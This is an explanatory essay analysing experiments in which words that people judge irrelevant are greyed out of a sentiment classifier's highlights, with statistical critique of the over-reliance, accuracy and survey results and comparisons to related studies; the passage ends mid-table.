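The vectors for opposites such as "excellent" and "terrible" tend to be close together because the words occur in similar contexts. *Sentiment Analysis* describes this as a problem for programs that use vectors to work out whether a word is favourable. It is less of a problem for the belief prediction model, which only has to decide whether a word is relevant, because opposites are usually both relevant or both irrelevant. LIME estimates whether the word pushed the AI towards a positive or negative prediction.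 Separating these tasks also helps with words whose meaning depends on the subject, such as "unpredictable", which is relevant whether it is praise for a plot or a complaint about a car's steering.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a word plays the same role in every review, and they suggest using vectors that depend on context. BERT, the basis of their classifier, can produce such vectors. The word "not" would then have a different vector before "tedious" than before "heard". But because the same word could have many different vectors, 100 labels might cover the possibilities less well.

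A simpler fix would be to treat a negation and the words it governs as one unit that keeps or loses its colour together. Older sentiment programs often assumed that a negation applies up to the next punctuation mark, and that rule would be easy to copy. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for fast reading that takes whole sentences into account. A language model shortens each sentence in stages, and the earlier a word is dropped, the lighter its grey. The darkest words still form grammatical sentences. In a test with 18 readers, people preferred this to a version that greyed out words according to how frequent they were. The tool wasn't meant for checking a classifier, but the result suggests that readers notice when greying ignores sentence structure.

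A current language model could also replace the belief prediction model. *Learning to Explain* (2026) prompted a language model to pick the important words in movie-review sentences and compared its choices with people's. The model found 77% of the words people had marked, but only 58% of its picks were words people had marked, so it would probably leave some filler in colour. Because it reads the whole sentence, it can treat "not" differently from one sentence to the next. A designer could show it one person's judgements as examples, so that its choices reflect what that person finds relevant.

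### Grey, hide or add a mark

Lai and colleagues describe four ways to show the words that the system has classified as irrelevant, but they tested only greying.

| Display | What the reader can still see | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the highlight from irrelevant words | How the relevant words influenced the model | Any sign that the model used the other words |
| Turn irrelevant words grey | The same, and which other words the model used | The direction and strength of their influence |
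| Keep their colour and add a wavy underline | Everything in the original highlights | Nothing, but the display is busier |
| Keep all the colours and add a mark to relevant words | Everything in the original highlights | Nothing, but the display is busier |

Removing the highlights from irrelevant words gives the cleanest display, but it can hide what decided the prediction. In the invented example, a reader would see only a red "tedious", a blue "superb" and the prediction "negative". If "this" and "not" are grey instead, the reader can see that the coloured words are evenly split and infer that the model got its extra support for "negative" from the grey ones. That is a good reason to distrust the prediction, although the reader can't confirm this inference from the display alone.

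Gu and colleagues point out that a summary doesn't show what it has left out. Greying keeps the words visible, but this only helps people who look at them. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), researchers interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them the tool by Gu and colleagues. Fifteen said they relied on skimming often or very often when reading long documents, though several warned that skimming could lead to serious mistakes, such as missing a hidden clause. For a person who skims a review and notices only red and blue, greying is not much different from removing the highlight.

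Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the original highlights and adding marks when faithfulness is critical, for example when engineers are looking for faults in a classifier. People then see both the model's reasons and the human judgement of relevance. However, the red "to" stays as prominent as before, which is the problem greying was meant to solve. How much the added marks would improve people's decisions is an open question.

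### Other goals and other judges

Besides relevance, Lai and colleagues propose abnormality, which emphasises reasons that people find surprising, and changeability, which favours reasons that somebody can act on, as possible goals for highlighting. All three come from research on how people choose among causes.

Miller illustrates changeability with an experiment about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious; she later dies. Three things outside his control, including heavy traffic, had delayed him, and so had his own decision to stop at a bar. Asked which event they would undo, people overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar.

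The goal determines what to ask and whom, as in these examples from Lai and colleagues.

| Use of the explanation | Goal | Who gives the input | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is favourable | Relevance | Consumers | Which words matter for the judgement |
| Assessing the risk of a loan | Relevance | Loan officers | How the applicant's features rank in importance |
| Finding faults in a classifier | Abnormality | Machine learning engineers | Which features the model should not use |
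| Discovering patterns in sales | Abnormality | Analysts | Which features have an unfamiliar link to sales |
| Helping a rejected loan applicant | Changeability | Applicants | Which features they could most easily change |

When the goal is to find a model's faults, the abnormal words can be the ones that people judge irrelevant. A display for engineers would then keep "this" and "to" in colour and could grey out "crap" and "cheap". The input step would also have to change. Lai and colleagues suggest showing people more of the reviews that the model gets wrong and using critique-based input, because people find it hard to list, unprompted, everything a model should ignore. The input step would then mainly collect the "disagree" answers, which Lai and colleagues discarded.

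Changeability is more personal. A loan applicant can usually cut down on credit checks more easily than raise their income, but circumstances differ, so other people's answers about what can be changed may be of little use. Selecting reasons by changeability also helps only if the model uses features that correspond to something a person can do.

The relevance judgements can come from the readers themselves, a panel of similar people, or experts. Readers know best what they consider relevant, but not all of them have time to judge words, and some will judge less carefully than others and get worse explanations as a result.

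It makes sense to have experts judge relevance where ordinary users don't know what to look for, but their time is expensive, so a language model might be used instead. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models from the Gemma, Llama and Mixtral families with a legal expert on a similar task, judging extracted explanations for the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. Agreement was at best fair, and the estimate is unreliable because it rests on only 30 documents. The expert was also more consistent than the models. Stronger models were available in 2026 and may agree more closely with experts.

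When a panel judges which words are relevant, the reader doesn't have to. Lai and colleagues formed a panel from the participants who had given critique-based input, took the majority answer for each word, and trained a single belief prediction model for everyone. This works best when people agree. In the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, an average of 200 words were removed, and at least half of the participants had marked 174 of them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) found more agreement on which words matter in movie-review sentences than in judgements of grammar or hate speech. For the movie sentences, though, the annotators were checking words that a language model had already picked, which makes agreement easier. When people disagree about relevance, as they often do with hate speech, a majority vote applies the majority's view even to readers who don't share it.

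Whoever chooses the panel therefore has some control over which words every later reader sees in colour. Lai and colleagues say that a developer might deliberately misrepresent users' views, and they leave open how to prevent this.

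## The first experiment: words greyed out from each reader's own judgements

In the first of their two experiments, Lai and colleagues used self-input. Each participant judged words in ten reviews, and those judgements determined which words were greyed out in the reviews they read afterwards. Participants liked these displays better than plain highlights, but their decisions did not improve and may have got worse in one group.

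### Three groups and twenty reviews

The 118 participants came from Prolific, a website through which researchers pay people to take part in studies. All of them lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, and half had at least a bachelor's degree. Lai and colleagues excluded anyone who failed simple questions about the purpose of the task. Each participant belonged to one of three groups of about 40 people:

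- The control group skipped the input step and later saw plain highlights.
- The open-ended group read ten reviews and typed the words they found important.
- The critique-based group read the same ten reviews and clicked "agree" or "disagree" for each highlighted word.

Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews while seeing the classifier's predictions and highlighted words. The classifier was a small BERT model, weak even by 2023 standards, and Lai and colleagues drew the reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong. In the two input groups, a separate belief prediction model for each person determined which words were greyed out, so two people in the same group could see different words in grey. Everyone completed a survey at the end.

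Lai and colleagues gave everyone the same reviews to reduce chance variation. Otherwise, one group might have done worse just because it got harder reviews. However, using a fixed sample later caused other problems.

### No improvement in decisions

Lai and colleagues compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which gives the probability, p, of differences at least as large as those observed if all three conditions had the same effect. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

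| Measure | p | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | Lowest in the open-ended group |
| Reliance | 0.06 | No significant difference |
| Over-reliance | 0.06 | Highest in the open-ended group |
| Time spent on the 20 reviews | 0.06 | Shorter in the input groups, especially the open-ended one |
| Mental demand | below 0.05 | Higher in both input groups |
| Perceived usefulness (three questions) | below 0.05 | Higher in both input groups |
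| Perceived understanding | below 0.05 | Higher in the critique-based group, borderline in the open-ended one |

The near-significant results for accuracy, reliance and over-reliance amount to a single result, because all three measures describe the same decisions and any two of them determine the third. The trend in those decisions was unfavourable to open-ended input.

The results don't show that greying has no effect either. With 40 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. If over-reliance had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, that would be more than nine points. An experiment of this size would then probably have missed a five-point rise or fall in over-reliance caused by greying.

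### Better ratings for more work

Participants answered survey questions about whether the AI's information was helpful, whether its assistance made the task easier, and whether they would feel comfortable using it to find reviews when choosing a movie. Both input groups gave higher ratings than the control group on all three questions, even though the open-ended group tended to make more mistakes with the AI than the control group did. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that people preferred hand-picked phrases to LIME's words but did not make better decisions with them.

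The experiment measures perceived understanding with a single statement, "I feel I had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions." A person can agree with this and be mistaken. Someone who sees "dull" and "superb" in colour and "this" in grey may conclude that the classifier reads reviews much as people do, even though "this" influenced the prediction. Asking people what the classifier will predict for a new review would be more informative.

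Some evidence suggests that working on an explanation improves understanding. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave 43 people explanations in the form of decision rules, and compared rules they could only read with rules they could rewrite. Those who could edit the rules understood the model better. The researchers attributed this to the generation effect, in which people learn more from material they produce than from material they only read. But rewriting a rule also changed the model, and a model that follows your own rules is easier to understand. In the greying-out experiment, nothing participants typed or clicked changed the movie classifier.

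In an earlier part of the same project, 14 students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They could see how accurate their rules were and had a more accurate set as a guide, but most still preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." If participants in the movie experiment had the same preference, they could easily have rated a display higher for agreeing with them, whether or not it helped them spot errors.

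Both input groups found the task more mentally demanding, although they did not feel notably more stressed or less successful. The survey came after the whole session, so people were probably including the ten reviews on which they had typed or clicked. The time measurements cover only the 20 reviews that everybody judged, so any time savings they show for the input groups leave out the time already spent on the input step.

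The open-ended group was the fastest and the least accurate, though neither difference was statistically significant. This pattern may also have arisen because some participants were tired of reading closely after typing words for ten reviews, and hurried. Their mistakes would then have little to do with which words were grey.

### Two difficult reviews

After seeing these results, Lai and colleagues looked at each of the 20 reviews separately. Mistakes were heavily concentrated in two of them, and the researchers concluded that the fixed sample had biased the results on accuracy and reliance.

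The details only partly fit that conclusion. Both input groups made fewer mistakes than the control group on the two difficult reviews, but more on other reviews, so leaving out the difficult pair would have made greying look worse. The pair does explain why greying could help so little. If most people judged the other 18 reviews correctly, there were few mistakes for greying to prevent there and many chances for it to cause new ones.

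Even the improvement on the two difficult reviews may not be due to greying. These reviews were first and last in the list, numbers 0 and 19. If participants read the reviews in that order, the control group read the first one before getting used to the task, while the input groups had already worked through ten reviews. Practice alone could then have helped the input groups on that review.

With only 20 reviews, each one also has a large effect on a person's scores. One review accounts for five percentage points of their accuracy and, if the AI's prediction is wrong, ten points of their over-reliance. If a display misleads everyone in a group about one more wrong prediction, the group's over-reliance rises by ten points.

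More participants would not have solved this problem. Frossard and Renaud (2019) explain in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* that the items in an experiment are a sample, just as the people are. Averaging each person's answers and comparing the averages, as Lai and colleagues did, allows conclusions about other people but not about other items. Frossard and Renaud imagine many laboratories that time how quickly people recognise pictures of landscapes and compare pictures whose file size is an even number of bytes with those whose size is odd. Given enough participants, nearly every laboratory would find a significant difference, and half of them would find that people recognise even-sized pictures faster. This is because either the even or the odd pictures in any one set happen to be slightly easier to recognise, and enough participants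 will always reveal that difference.

The movie experiment is less vulnerable than this example, because all three groups read every review, so a review's difficulty affects them all. But greying may help with one review and do harm with another, and the mistakes on individual reviews suggest that it did. The average effect then depends on which reviews the researchers drew. The set included only ten of the classifier's 74 wrong predictions on the test reviews, and a different ten might have reversed the effect. Lai and colleagues later reused the same 20 reviews with a panel's judgements and again found no improvement, as one would expect if the reviews were the problem.

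### Typed words and clicked words

Lai and colleagues suggest that the open-ended group also did poorly because its participants supplied too few words and too narrow a range of them. They typed an average of 11.1 different words over ten reviews, while participants in the critique-based group agreed with an average of 51.9. The critique-based forms listed ten words for each review, or at most 100 different words, so participants accepted at least half of them. Some of those clicks were probably careless, since agreeing is easier than thinking of a word and typing it.

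The two groups also chose different kinds of words. The ten words that people typed most often were "masterpiece", "good", "amazing", "beautiful", "happy", "believable", "enjoyable", "heart", "great" and "real", none of them negative. The ten words that the critique-based group agreed with most often included "annoying", "waste" and "worst".

Lai and colleagues don't explain why people typed so few unfavourable words. One possible reason is that reviewers often praise a film with a single adjective but need a phrase to criticise it. For example, the science-fiction review from the input step includes the complaint "only one song played over and over again", but no single word in it is worth typing. The critique form avoids this difficulty by showing people words like "annoying". The shortage of unfavourable words may matter less than it seems, because words with opposite meanings tend to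 have similar vectors, so a belief prediction model trained only on praise may still predict that a complaint is relevant.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing what two participants saw for the Durbin review, which the classifier got wrong. For the participant who had typed words, "this" and "to" were still red. Each occurs three times in the review, so these two words alone added six red marks in support of the wrong answer. For the participant who had used the critique form, both words were grey. The open-ended group made more mistakes than the critique-based group on this review and on one other that Lai and colleagues mention.

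This plausibly explains why typing worked less well than clicking. It doesn't explain why people who typed words might do worse than people who saw plain highlights, which also leave "this" and "to" in red. If greying did harm, it must have removed colour from words that supported the right answer, or made the remaining red words more conspicuous by fading those around them. The first could well have happened, since the open-ended displays often greyed out "best" and "like".

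The example isn't typical of the open-ended group either. Their displays greyed out "this" more often than any other word, so many of these participants would have seen it in grey. The belief prediction models probably differed a good deal between participants because they had so few typed words to learn from.

Another of the researchers' checks counts against the explanation. For reviews that the classifier got wrong, the share of coloured words supporting the correct answer was higher in both input groups than with plain highlights. If people followed the balance of colours, both groups should have over-relied less than the control group, but the open-ended group, if anything, over-relied more. Lai and colleagues suggest that the content of the review and of the highlighted words may influence people more than the number of words in each colour. That seems right for movie reviews, which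 most people can judge without help.

All these explanations came after the disappointing result, and 20 reviews offer many chances to find one that seems to support an explanation. If 20% of people misjudged each review whichever display they saw, two groups of 40 would still differ by more than 17 percentage points on about one review in 20 by chance. The difference between 11.1 and 51.9 words is far too large to be chance, but its link to the mistakes is a guess. A new experiment could test that link by requiring some participants to type one word per review and others five, then comparing their decisions.

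### What the input step itself may have changed

The control group differed from the other two in more than the colour of some words.

| | Control | Open-ended | Critique-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ten extra reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gave judgements about words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the model's highlights on the extra reviews | No | No | Yes |
| Saw greyed-out words later | No | Yes | Yes |

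Any of these differences could have affected the ratings and the decisions, and the design can't separate their effects. The AI was also more accurate for the critique-based group. Its predictions were right for eight of the ten reviews in the input step and ten of the next 20, or 60% overall, compared with 50% for the control group. This higher accuracy, especially at the start, could have raised participants' opinion of the AI even if the grey words had no effect.

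Lai and colleagues attribute the higher usefulness ratings to people's sense of control over the AI, and the faster work to practice, because neither effect appeared in their second experiment, which had no input step. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) gives some support to the explanation about control. In that study, 180 people decided whether to rely on a model's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the transparent version and 60.2% the opaque one. The movie participants, though, could change only the display, not the predictions.

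*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) is a closer parallel. Participants saw short textbook extracts, each with a simple classifier's guess at the subject (history or computer science) and the five words that had contributed most to that guess. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the guesses, and a third also edited the list of words. The second and third groups thought the classifier was learning from them and had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated, but it stayed the same throughout.

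Honeycutt and colleagues found in a study of 144 crowd workers, and again in one of 94 students, that editing the words had no significant effect on how much people trusted the classifier, how accurate they thought it was or how relevant they found its words. But people in all the groups thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. Familiarity alone can evidently improve people's opinion of a text classifier. In the movie experiment, the input groups had seen 30 reviews by the time they filled in the survey, while the control group had seen only 20.

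Giving input can even lower people's opinion of a system. In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the boxes an AI had drawn around faces in photographs thought the AI had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers suspect that fixing an obvious mistake makes it more memorable, while choosing important words feels more like teaching the AI how one thinks.

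The textbook experiments don't rule out an effect of control in the movie experiment. Participants in the textbook experiments rated trust and accuracy, not usefulness, and even the group that gave no feedback had to rate how relevant the words were. More importantly, the highlights never changed in response to anyone's edits, whereas participants in the movie experiment could see words turn grey after saying which ones mattered. To isolate the effect of the grey words, Lai and colleagues would have needed a fourth group that judged words in the same ten reviews and then saw plain highlights. In their second experiment, they kept the grey words and removed the input step.

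## The second experiment: words greyed out from a panel's judgements

In Lai and colleagues' second experiment, participants no longer judged words themselves. Instead, other people's judgements determined which words turned grey. On newly drawn reviews, participants who saw these displays accepted far fewer of the classifier's wrong predictions than those who saw plain highlights, but they did no better on the 20 reviews from the first experiment.

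### One panel and four groups

The panel was the whole critique-based group from the first experiment, about 40 people. A single belief prediction model learned from their majority answers, so everyone who read the same review now saw the same words in grey.

A majority vote cancels out much careless clicking. If each panel member independently gave the sensible answer for a word 70% of the time, the majority vote would be right about 95% of the time with 15 people and more than 99% of the time with 40, so a much smaller panel would probably have been enough. Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, such as rejecting "annoying" because the review as a whole is favourable.

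The 161 participants came from Prolific, as before, and formed four groups of about 40. Two groups judged the fixed sample, the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment. The other two judged a random sample, with 20 reviews drawn separately for each participant. In each pair, one group saw plain highlights and the other saw greyed-out words. The classifier was still the small BERT model, weak even by 2023 standards, and half of its predictions in every set were wrong.

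Drawing a separate set of reviews for each participant removes most of the problem with the fixed sample. The classifier made 74 mistakes on the test reviews, and each participant in a random-sample group saw ten of them. Forty participants therefore made about 400 decisions on wrong predictions, an average of five or six per mistake, and almost all of the 74 would have come up. If greying misled everyone who saw one of these reviews, the group's over-reliance would rise by little more than one percentage point, compared with ten points on the fixed sample.

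### Fewer wrong predictions accepted

These are the results for the random sample.

| | Plain highlights | Words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with correct predictions | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Lai and colleagues report the first three rows, and all three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05). The last row follows from the others because half of the predictions were correct, so reliance is the average of over-reliance and agreement with correct predictions. This gives agreement with correct predictions of 2 × 69.0 − 44.4 = 93.6% with plain highlights and 2 × 63.3 − 31.5 = 95.1% with greying.

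The last row is encouraging for greying, because people who had only become more suspicious of the AI would also have rejected more of its correct predictions. The 1.5-point difference is small and may be chance, but there is no sign that people made new mistakes as their over-reliance fell. Out of 20 reviews, the average participant misjudged about five with plain highlights and between three and four with greying.

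The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. If over-reliance had a standard deviation of 20 points between people, the 95% confidence interval around the 12.9-point fall would run from about 4 to 22 points. With groups this small, a difference would have to reach about nine points to be statistically significant. If greying really lowered over-reliance by only five points, any significant fall the experiment found would be an overestimate.

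### What the gain would be in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, this classifier would be right 85.2% of the time, not half the time. Applying the table's rates to that accuracy gives

- plain highlights: 0.852 × 93.6% + 0.148 × 55.6% = 88.0% correct decisions
- words greyed out: 0.852 × 95.1% + 0.148 × 68.5% = 91.2% correct decisions

Here 55.6% and 68.5% are the shares of wrong predictions that people rejected. The gain shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.2 because people have fewer wrong predictions to reject. For every 1,000 reviews, the numbers would look like this (the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding).

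| | Classifier alone | Person with plain highlights | Person with greyed-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 148 | 66 | 47 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 0 | 55 | 42 |
| Wrong final decisions | 148 | 120 | 88 |

Preventing 32 wrong decisions in 1,000 is still useful, but 13 of those come from the small rise in agreement with correct predictions, for which Lai and colleagues report no statistical test. If that rise was due to chance, the gain in ordinary use is about 19 fewer wrong decisions in 1,000.

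A more accurate classifier would leave people less room to improve on it. At 95% accuracy, close to the best systems of 2023, the same rates would give 91.7% correct decisions with plain highlights and 93.8% with greying, both worse than accepting every prediction. On these figures, people improve on the classifier only if its accuracy is below about 93% with greying, or about 90% with plain highlights.

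All of this assumes that people treat a prediction the same way whether half of the predictions are wrong or only one in seven, which is probably false. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people to look for a letter T among similar L shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around the supposed T. In one of their experiments, 208 people worked with an AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. Sometimes the box marked an L in an image that contained no T, an error that anyone could spot by looking inside the box. Almost everyone caught these errors when the AI was right half the time, but people missed significantly more of them when it was right 95% of the time.

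The participants got no feedback on their answers, so they must have formed an impression of the AI from the images. That impression seems to matter, because among people whose AI was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The evidence for complacency isn't strong, though. Each person with the 95%-accurate AI saw only two boxes of the kind described, and a larger experiment by Matzen and colleagues, with AI accuracies from 70% to 90%, found only a non-significant trend in the same direction.

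If readers of movie reviews behave similarly, over-reliance would be higher in ordinary use than in the experiment, with or without greying, and people would reject fewer correct predictions. It's hard to say how the difference between the displays would change, because there would be more wrong acceptances for greying to prevent, but people who have stopped checking may not look at the colours. The 3.2-point gain is therefore a rough guide, and nobody has measured it with a realistic share of errors.

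### No improvement on the old reviews

On the fixed sample, greying made no significant difference to accuracy, reliance or over-reliance, and the trend was slightly negative, as in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this to confirm that the 20 reviews, two of which accounted for most of the mistakes, had biased the earlier results.

The random-sample groups differed from the first experiment in both the source of the judgements and the choice of reviews. The fixed-sample groups help to rule out the explanation that the panel's judgements were simply better than people's own, because better judgements should have helped on the old reviews as well. The choice of reviews therefore seems to have mattered more, unless the difference is due to chance. If so, greying based on a reader's own judgements might work just as well on random reviews, but Lai and colleagues had no group that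 could show this.

Chance is a serious possibility. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warn against concluding that two effects differ because only one passed a significance test. Suppose one study finds an effect of 12 points and another finds 4, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 8 points with a standard error of about 7, well within the range of chance.

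Lai and colleagues don't report a test of whether greying's effect differs between the two samples, so they haven't shown that it does. With a standard deviation of 20 points between people, the effects on over-reliance would have to differ by more than about 12 points to be significantly different. Greying lowered over-reliance by 12.9 points on the random sample and gave no useful reduction on the fixed one, so the difference may or may not be significant.

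Even a real difference between the samples wouldn't mean that the fixed sample was faulty. Suppose the effect of greying on over-reliance varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average effect for the ten wrong predictions in the fixed sample would then typically be seven or eight points away from the average for all 74. If we also allow for chance differences between participants, a set of ten would show no benefit about one time in 15 if the true average fall in over-reliance were 13 points, and about one time in five if it were seven.

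The random sample gives the better estimate, since it covers nearly all of the classifier's mistakes. But the fixed sample should still count, because its results make it more likely that the true average effect is smaller than 12.9 points.

### People felt they understood the AI better

The survey was the same as in the first experiment. In both samples, participants who saw greyed-out words agreed more strongly that they had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions. Workload, perceived usefulness and time spent did not differ significantly (p = 0.76 for time on the random sample).

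The second experiment found no significant effect on usefulness ratings, so Lai and colleagues attribute the higher ratings in the first experiment to people's sense of control. They may be right, but this again compares a significant result with a non-significant one from a different group of people. The extra mental demand also disappeared in the second experiment, and it is easier to attribute to the input step.

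Participants' ratings of the AI were a poor guide to whether greying improved their decisions. Greying helped them avoid mistakes on the random sample but not on the fixed one, yet they felt they understood the AI better in both. Even on the random sample, they did not find the AI significantly more helpful. Lai and colleagues suggest that greyed displays are easier to take in because they are sparser and less noisy. That would explain why participants felt they understood the AI better in both samples.

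The survey also adds more chances for a lucky result. Lai and colleagues compared nine measures in each of two samples, so even if greying had no effect, about one of the 18 tests would be expected to come out significant. Five did, but three of those (accuracy, reliance and over-reliance on the random sample) describe the same decisions. The other two are the increases in perceived understanding, which had already appeared in the first experiment for the critique-based group and, just about, for the open-ended one. The finding that greying makes people feel they understand the AI therefore has more support than the finding that it reduces over-reliance, which has appeared once.

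### Whether the balance of colours explains the effect

As in the first experiment, Lai and colleagues measured the share of coloured words that supported the correct answer, counting every occurrence of a word. These are the averages for the random sample.

| Share of coloured words supporting the correct answer | Plain highlights | Words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a wrong prediction | 35.9% | 43.5% |
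| Reviews with a correct prediction | 77.7% | 79.2% |

When the prediction was wrong, the share rose from 35.9% to 43.5% because words that supported the correct answer kept their colour about 1.4 times as often as words that opposed it. When the prediction was correct, the ratio was only about 1.1. This fits the explanation proposed by Lai and colleagues that words like "this" and "to" contribute more to the classifier's mistakes than to its correct predictions. Greying then removes more of the support for a wrong prediction than of the evidence against it, even though the belief prediction model has no information about which predictions are wrong.

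But 43.5% is less than half, so in the average review with a wrong prediction, most of the words left coloured after greying continued to support the wrong answer. A reader who went with the more common colour would still have accepted the prediction.

An average can hide individual reviews in which the majority changed sides, and the explanation could still hold if there were enough of them. Over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%, which means that people accepted 29% fewer wrong predictions. Even if every acceptance of a wrong prediction came from following the more common colour, greying would have had to overturn the misleading majority in 29% of the reviews that had one. If the shares for individual reviews form a bell curve, and greying shifts the curve without changing its width, then a shift from 35.9% to 43.5% can overturn at most about 20% of the misleading majorities, however wide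 the curve is.

On those assumptions, counting colours could account for at most two-thirds of the improvement. The real figure is probably lower, because some people must have accepted wrong predictions after misreading the review themselves. It could be higher if greying also made the shares more uneven between reviews, which is possible when fewer coloured words remain.

A more direct objection comes from the fixed sample, where greying also raised the share of coloured words that supported the correct answer when the prediction was wrong, but over-reliance did not fall. A better balance of colours evidently isn't enough to improve decisions.

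Something else must have helped, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that the grey words act as a warning. Lai and colleagues suggest that grey shows where the model's reasons conflict with human intuition, and Chen and colleagues think people need such conflicts to spot errors. A reader who sees that a prediction of "negative" rests largely on grey words may go back to the text. If so, over-reliance should have dropped most for reviews where greying removed most of the support for the wrong answer. Lai and colleagues could check this with the decisions they already have.

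The other possible explanation is that less colour means less influence. In the hotel experiment by Lai and Tan, even randomly chosen highlights made people agree with the AI more often, so colour seems to persuade people whichever words it marks. Removing some of the colour might leave them freer to judge the review for themselves. This need not reduce their agreement with correct predictions, because a person who reads a clearly favourable review will usually call it favourable without help. Participants with greyed-out words didn't spend noticeably longer on the task, which is weak evidence against the idea that they read more carefully.

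If grey works as a warning, the panel's judgements are essential, but if people just need less colour, a designer could highlight three words instead of ten and save the cost of a panel. A group that saw the same number of words greyed out at random would have distinguished between these two explanations.

### Comparisons the experiment left out

The experiment also had no group that judged the reviews without any AI, so it can't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* counts only following the AI as reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when their own would have been different.

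The missing number, how many of these reviews people would have misjudged without the AI, makes a large difference here. The table shows, for different values of that number, how often people would have abandoned a correct answer of their own for the AI's wrong one. Its figures hold only if seeing the wrong prediction never saved anyone from a mistake they would have made alone.

| Reviews people would misjudge alone | Switched to the wrong answer with plain highlights | Switched with greyed-out words |
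|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 14% |
| 30% | 21% | 2% |

Greying removes about a third of the AI's harmful influence in the first row and nearly all of it in the last. A figure as high as 30% could be right, because a classifier tends to fail on reviews that are mixed, ironic or confusing, and people find those hard too. To avoid this problem, Matzen and colleagues used a simulated AI, so they could place its errors on images that were no harder than the others.

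Without this comparison, we also can't tell whether the AI helped. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone judged 82% of beer reviews correctly. If people could do as well on these movie reviews, then greying only returned them to the accuracy they would have had with no AI, and plain highlights left them about seven points below it. The AI could still be useful in ordinary use, since the experiment contained far more wrong predictions than people would normally meet. But the result would then show only that greying limits the damage when the AI is wrong, not that it helps people use the AI.

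A group that saw only the predictions would have been useful too. One-sided highlights increased over-reliance on wrong predictions about beer reviews, and the two-sided highlights in the movie experiment may have done the same. If so, some of the improvement from greying could come from undoing harm the highlights caused, and the simplest remedy would be to show no highlights.

### No replication so far

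As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or re-analysis of this experiment, and Guo and colleagues did not include it in their re-analysis. They found that most highlights on product reviews could add almost nothing, which gives some reason for caution because judging movie reviews is a very similar task. But greying could still help real readers by making a misleading display less misleading, which is help a perfect reader wouldn't need.

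Later papers have cited the method without testing it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) mentions it as a way to reduce over-reliance, but did not measure over-reliance in its experiments. The paper uses a program in place of human users to find out which properties an explanation needs for a given task, and proposes choosing explanations for each user on that basis.

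There is some demand for displays of this kind. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who had used AI explanations to identify fake reviews suggested making word highlighting more selective and less cluttered. They also wanted notes explaining why particular words mattered, which greying doesn't provide. The movie experiments give good reason not to treat such opinions about a display as evidence that it improves decisions.

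A convincing replication would have to be much larger. It would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance of 6.5 points, half of what Lai and colleagues found, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. With separately drawn reviews and five groups (no AI, predictions only, plain highlights, words greyed out by a panel's judgements, and words greyed out at random), that comes to about 750 people. Each would judge 20 reviews, a modest amount of work for an online experiment.

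## When people draw the highlights themselves, and when the answer is wrong

The panel's judgements reduced over-reliance on a new sample of reviews. People can also draw the whole highlight themselves. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights drawn by people with highlights computed from a model. Participants found the human ones more helpful but did not make better decisions with them.

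### Human and machine highlights on the same questions

The task was to check answers to questions about short passages. In the first stage, 40 people answered such questions and then explained their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. They produced 82 written explanations and 74 sets of highlights, with about 15 words in each set. About 88% of their answers were right. The wrong answers were also useful because they came with highlights that supported them.

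The AI was a version of BERT, and the researchers used two methods to score how much each word influenced its answer. Integrated gradients gradually changes a blank input into the real passage and adds up each word's contribution to the change in output. Conservative LRP works backwards from the output, dividing the model's score among the parts of the network until every word has a share. The displays showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, to make the AI highlights look more like the human ones.

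In the second stage, 136 other people each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations. Five groups of 15 or 16 people judged the same questions with different highlights.

| Highlights | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Estimated over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 81% | 33% |
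| None | 95 of 120 | 79% | 36% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 73% | 50% |
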